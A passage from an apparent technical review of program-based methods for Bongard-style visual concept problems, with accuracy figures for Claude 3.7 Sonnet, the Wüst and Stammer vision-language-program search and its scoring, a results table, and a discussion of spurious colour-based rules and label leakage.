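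To test the checking step alone, the researchers supplied the official rule and held out two pictures at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 83.5% of the held-out pictures correctly by itself, 82.1% with programs only and 86.5% with both. Programs did better on spatial rules (79.2% against 74.4%) and worse on number (75.6% against 87.8%). The researchers suggest this is because many number problems require a different way of dividing each picture into parts, which is difficult to put into code.

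A reader can see exactly how a program sorted a picture and check whether the program matches the rule in words. A program can sort the examples well without matching the rule. With five example pictures from each group, an irrelevant measurement with a freely chosen threshold would sort at least nine of the ten correctly about 4% of the time. How the model comes up with the rules remains unexplained, and this step causes some of the failures. In problem 75, where a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc, the model never proposed the right concept, although it did well on earlier problems about triangles and about concavity.

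### Programs built on a model's words

In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, by Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, a vision-language model first suggests a vocabulary of objects, properties and actions for the problem, then lists which of them occur in each picture. A search program with no neural network then looks for a logical rule that fits these lists, such as "there is a birthday cake and there are candles".

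The search favours words that are common in the positive pictures and rare in the negative ones. It weights each word by the share of positive pictures that contain it, multiplied by the share of its occurrences that are in positive pictures. A word in all six positive pictures and two negative ones gets 1 × 6/8 = 0.75. A word in three positive pictures and no negative ones gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Among the rules that sort the most examples correctly, the search picks the one with the highest combined weight.

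The table gives the average accuracy of five open models that answered directly or through programs, with chance at 50%.

| Dataset | Direct (%) | With programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 (computer-drawn objects, logical rules) | 48.5 | 75.2 |
| Bongard-HOI | 64.3 | 72.9 |
| COCOLogic (photographs, logical rules) | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| Bongard-RWR (Bongard's concepts in real-world images) | 50.1 | 53.3 |
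| Bongard-OpenWorld | 63.0 | 64.2 |

The programs help most when the rule logically combines things that have ordinary names. They help little with Bongard's own concepts, presumably because a list of objects and properties leaves out most of what those problems are about. Wüst and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't yet handle spatial relations well. Depeweg's hand-written language could express some, such as one figure being inside another.

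Wüst and colleagues also gave the symbolic descriptions to a language model and had it find the rule without the search. It did worse, so they attribute the gains mainly to the search rather than the symbols. This conflicts with Vaishnav and Tammet's conclusion, but Wüst and colleagues' experiment is better controlled because it keeps the descriptions and changes only the reasoning.

The readable rules make some mistakes easy to find. Given 20 example images for "carrying a surfboard", one model produced a program that required only that someone was holding something, which was true of 96% of the examples. With 100 images, the search found a more specific rule that mentioned the surfboard. In CLEVR-Hans3, the researchers noticed that some of Qwen3-VL's programs relied on the colours red and gold, which had nothing to do with the intended rules. Deleting the two words from the vocabulary raised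 accuracy by 13.3%.

After this deletion, no rule can mention gold, but the answers may still depend on it. The vision-language model assigns the remaining words, and it might be more likely to label an object "metal" if it is gold. This would again be leakage, through a word instead of a decimal. A reader of the program can see that the answer depends on "metal", but not which features of the picture led the model to assign that word. One could test for this leakage by recolouring the objects and checking whether the model's other words for them change.
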